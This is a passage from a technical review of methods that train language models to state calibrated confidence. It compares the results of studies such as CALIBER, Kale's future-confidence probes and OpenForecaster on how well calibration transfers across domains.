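The method in *CALIBER* trains a model to state two confidences. The first, stated before the reasoning, should match the share of the model's attempts at that question that are right. The second, stated after the answer, should predict whether that answer is right. The researchers trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics and compared this method with single-confidence methods under the same conditions.

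The table compares RLCR with a variant whose target is the success rate and with the two-confidence method, which is scored on its second confidence. Each cell gives the ECE, then the AUROC.

| Model and method | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, RLCR | 0.092 / 0.753 | 0.149 / 0.601 | 0.161 / 0.814 | 0.546 / 0.655 |
| 7B, success rate | 0.079 / 0.793 | 0.218 / 0.622 | 0.121 / 0.840 | 0.464 / 0.657 |
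| 7B, two confidences | 0.028 / 0.806 | 0.093 / 0.585 | 0.082 / 0.809 | 0.296 / 0.669 |
| 30B, RLCR | 0.029 / 0.807 | 0.130 / 0.618 | 0.144 / 0.808 | 0.437 / 0.670 |
| 30B, success rate | 0.039 / 0.787 | 0.090 / 0.733 | 0.183 / 0.868 | 0.492 / 0.683 |
| 30B, two confidences | 0.022 / 0.797 | 0.025 / 0.731 | 0.111 / 0.857 | 0.399 / 0.673 |

With two confidences, the models had the lowest ECE on GPQA and TriviaQA at both sizes, and they clearly passed the constant-confidence check. The 7B model was right 78% of the time on mathematics, and always stating 78% would have given ECEs of about 0.40 on GPQA, 0.15 on TriviaQA and 0.73 on SimpleQA. The model had therefore learned to be less confident on harder questions from other subjects.

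The 7B model was still overconfident on SimpleQA, where every model was right only about 5% of the time. Its ECE of 0.296 corresponds to an average confidence of about 35%. Stating 5% confidence for every answer would have given an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about 0.05, compared with the model's 0.163. Yet the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on SimpleQA than on GPQA, where its ECE was much lower. A developer with some SimpleQA outcomes could use them to lower the model's stated confidence while keeping its ranking of answers.

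On SimpleQA, the best method depends on the measure. At 30B, a simplified version of DCPO had a better ECE than the two-confidence method (0.374 against 0.399) but a worse AUROC (0.599 against 0.673).

### Probes outside their subject

The linear probe in Damani and colleagues' experiment shows how a confidence estimate can fail in a new domain. On HotpotQA its ECE was 0.10, close to the classifier's. On CommonsenseQA its ECE was 0.81, although the model was right 91% of the time, so the probe must have given most of these answers a confidence of around 10%. A probe trained on mathematics did better on average, but its AUROC still fell from 0.65 to 0.53 on other subjects. PostCal, a larger network, kept more of its ability to rank but still lost much of it.

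Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly before it starts answering. Such a probe can be trained directly on whether the model's answers were right or wrong. Kale's alternative first trains a probe on the same right-or-wrong labels, but this probe reads the model's internal state after the answer. A second probe reads the state before the answer and is trained to reproduce the first probe's probabilities, which serve as the stated probabilities it learns from.

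Across five open models, the stated probabilities were the better target within a subject, raising the AUROC from 0.696 to 0.731 on factual questions, from 0.628 to 0.696 on logic and from 0.634 to 0.652 on mathematics. They also gave a lower ECE on new datasets from the same subject, with the smallest improvement in mathematics. But the probes did substantially worse when Kale moved them from one subject to another, and Kale concludes that they generalise mainly within a subject.

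Even the result within a subject needs some care, because the second probe indirectly used far more outcomes than the rival probe. It learned from as few as 25 of the teacher probe's probabilities, but the teacher had learned from the full training set of about a thousand labelled answers. The rival probe had only 25 labels. A low ECE on a new dataset is also weak evidence here, because Kale selected the questions so that models got between 35% and 65% of them right. Always stating 50% on such data gives an ECE of at most 0.15, and the two kinds of probe had ECEs of 0.133 and 0.161 on factual questions.

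Calibration seems to transfer especially poorly when success is predicted before the model answers. Ni and colleagues built a version of CoCal that reads only the question. From mathematics to factual questions, its ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.268 and its AUROC fell from 0.785 to 0.650, whereas the ECE of the version that reads the whole response stayed at about 0.10. A plausible reason is that a probe that reads only the question must learn which topics are hard for the model, and learning which mathematics problems are hard is little help in predicting which factual questions the model will answer incorrectly.

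### From forecasting to exam questions

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, tested a larger change of domain, from chance events to questions with fixed answers. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and about 52,000 open-ended questions that language models had written from news articles published up to April 2025. Each open-ended question asked for a short answer, usually the name of a person or place.

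For the open-ended questions, the model gave one answer and a probability. Its reward was the RLCR reward plus an extra point for a right answer. With the RLCR reward alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. The extra point reduced this to about 4%.

The resulting model, OpenForecaster, was also better calibrated than the original on SimpleQA, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, none of which involve forecasting. This is encouraging because the model had learned from outcomes that nobody could have known in advance, but on these benchmarks it had to judge its own knowledge. The result doesn't show whether the model also became better at giving its correct answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. If the original model was overconfident on these benchmarks, training that made it less sure of everything would have produced the same improvement in calibration.

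Chandak and colleagues also found that learning did not carry over well between question formats, even within forecasting. They trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes-or-no questions, 20,000 open-ended questions, or 10,000 of each. They scored open-ended forecasts with RLCR's reward, which is zero for a stated confidence of 0% and higher for better forecasts.

| Training questions | Open-ended test: score | Yes-or-no test |
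|---|---|---|
| None | −0.009 | – |
| Yes-or-no only | 0.004 | improved |
| Open-ended only | 0.086 | no improvement |
| Half of each | 0.065 | improved |

The model's stated probability means different things in the two formats. For a yes-or-no question, it is the chance of "yes", so a confident model may write 3%. For an open-ended question, it is the chance that the model's own guess is right, so 3% means very low confidence. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of format, though, because the yes-or-no questions came from the forecasting site Manifold and the open-ended ones from *Forbes* articles. Training on a mix of both kinds of question kept most of the gain on both tests, so a developer who expects both formats should train on both.

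### Outcomes and stated probabilities compared

Most of these methods learned from outcomes. When they used stated probabilities, these came from counts of the model's own correct answers or from a probe trained on them.

The closest comparison, in *CALIBER*, is between RLCR and a variant that differs only in using the success rate as the target for the stated confidence. Across three out-of-domain tests and two model sizes, the variant had a lower ECE in three of the six cases and a higher ECE in the other three. Its AUROC was higher in all six, by between 0.002 and 0.115. This makes sense because a success rate is a less noisy measure of how hard a question is for the model. The largest AUROC gap is doubtful because it comes from the 30B models on GPQA, which also differed in accuracy. The RLCR model was right 43% of the time and the success-rate model 59%.

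The result is different when the model states two confidences. The researchers swapped the targets, training the final confidence on success rates and the first on single outcomes. This raised the ECE of the final confidence in all six out-of-domain cases, for example from 0.296 to 0.529 for the 7B model on SimpleQA. On mathematics, the swapped 7B model had a slightly lower ECE (0.024 against 0.028), so a developer who tested only on the training subject would have picked the version that was less well calibrated in other domains. Because the swap changed both targets at once, it doesn't show which change raised the out-of-domain ECE.

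Ni and colleagues also trained CoCal with two kinds of target. One was the plain outcome. The other, which is the version in the table, was the model's success rate on the question if the answer was right and zero if it was wrong. On factual questions the two had nearly the same AUROC (0.726 and 0.725). If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, the second kind of target averages only 36%, so the network learns to give probabilities that are too low. This helps when the new questions are harder. The second target gave a lower ECE than the plain outcome on SQuAD (0.037 against 0.074), where the model was right 32% of the time, but a higher one on WebQuestions (0.143 against 0.130), where the model was right 57% of the time.

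Lin and colleagues' older experiment with GPT-3 also had mixed results: training on success rates worked better for one new kind of question, and training on outcomes worked better for another. Qiu and colleagues' models kept the advantage they gained from training on Bayesian guesses when they moved from flights to hotels, but that advantage was in accuracy rather than calibration.

There seems to be no matched test of whether calibration learned from outside probabilities, such as market prices, carries over to new domains as well as calibration learned from outcomes. It would require training one copy of a model on market prices and another on the outcomes of the same events, then testing both on another subject. Levy scored the price-trained models only on further questions from the same market.

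Prices could easily do badly in such a test, because their errors differ between subjects. Suppose a developer relabels Kalshi's 75-cent political contracts as 89% to remove the bias that Le found. If the model then applied the same correction to weather, where contracts at that price paid out 69% of the time, its error would grow from 6 points to 20. A correction learned from political outcomes would increase the error just as much, so the developer would need some weather outcomes in either case.
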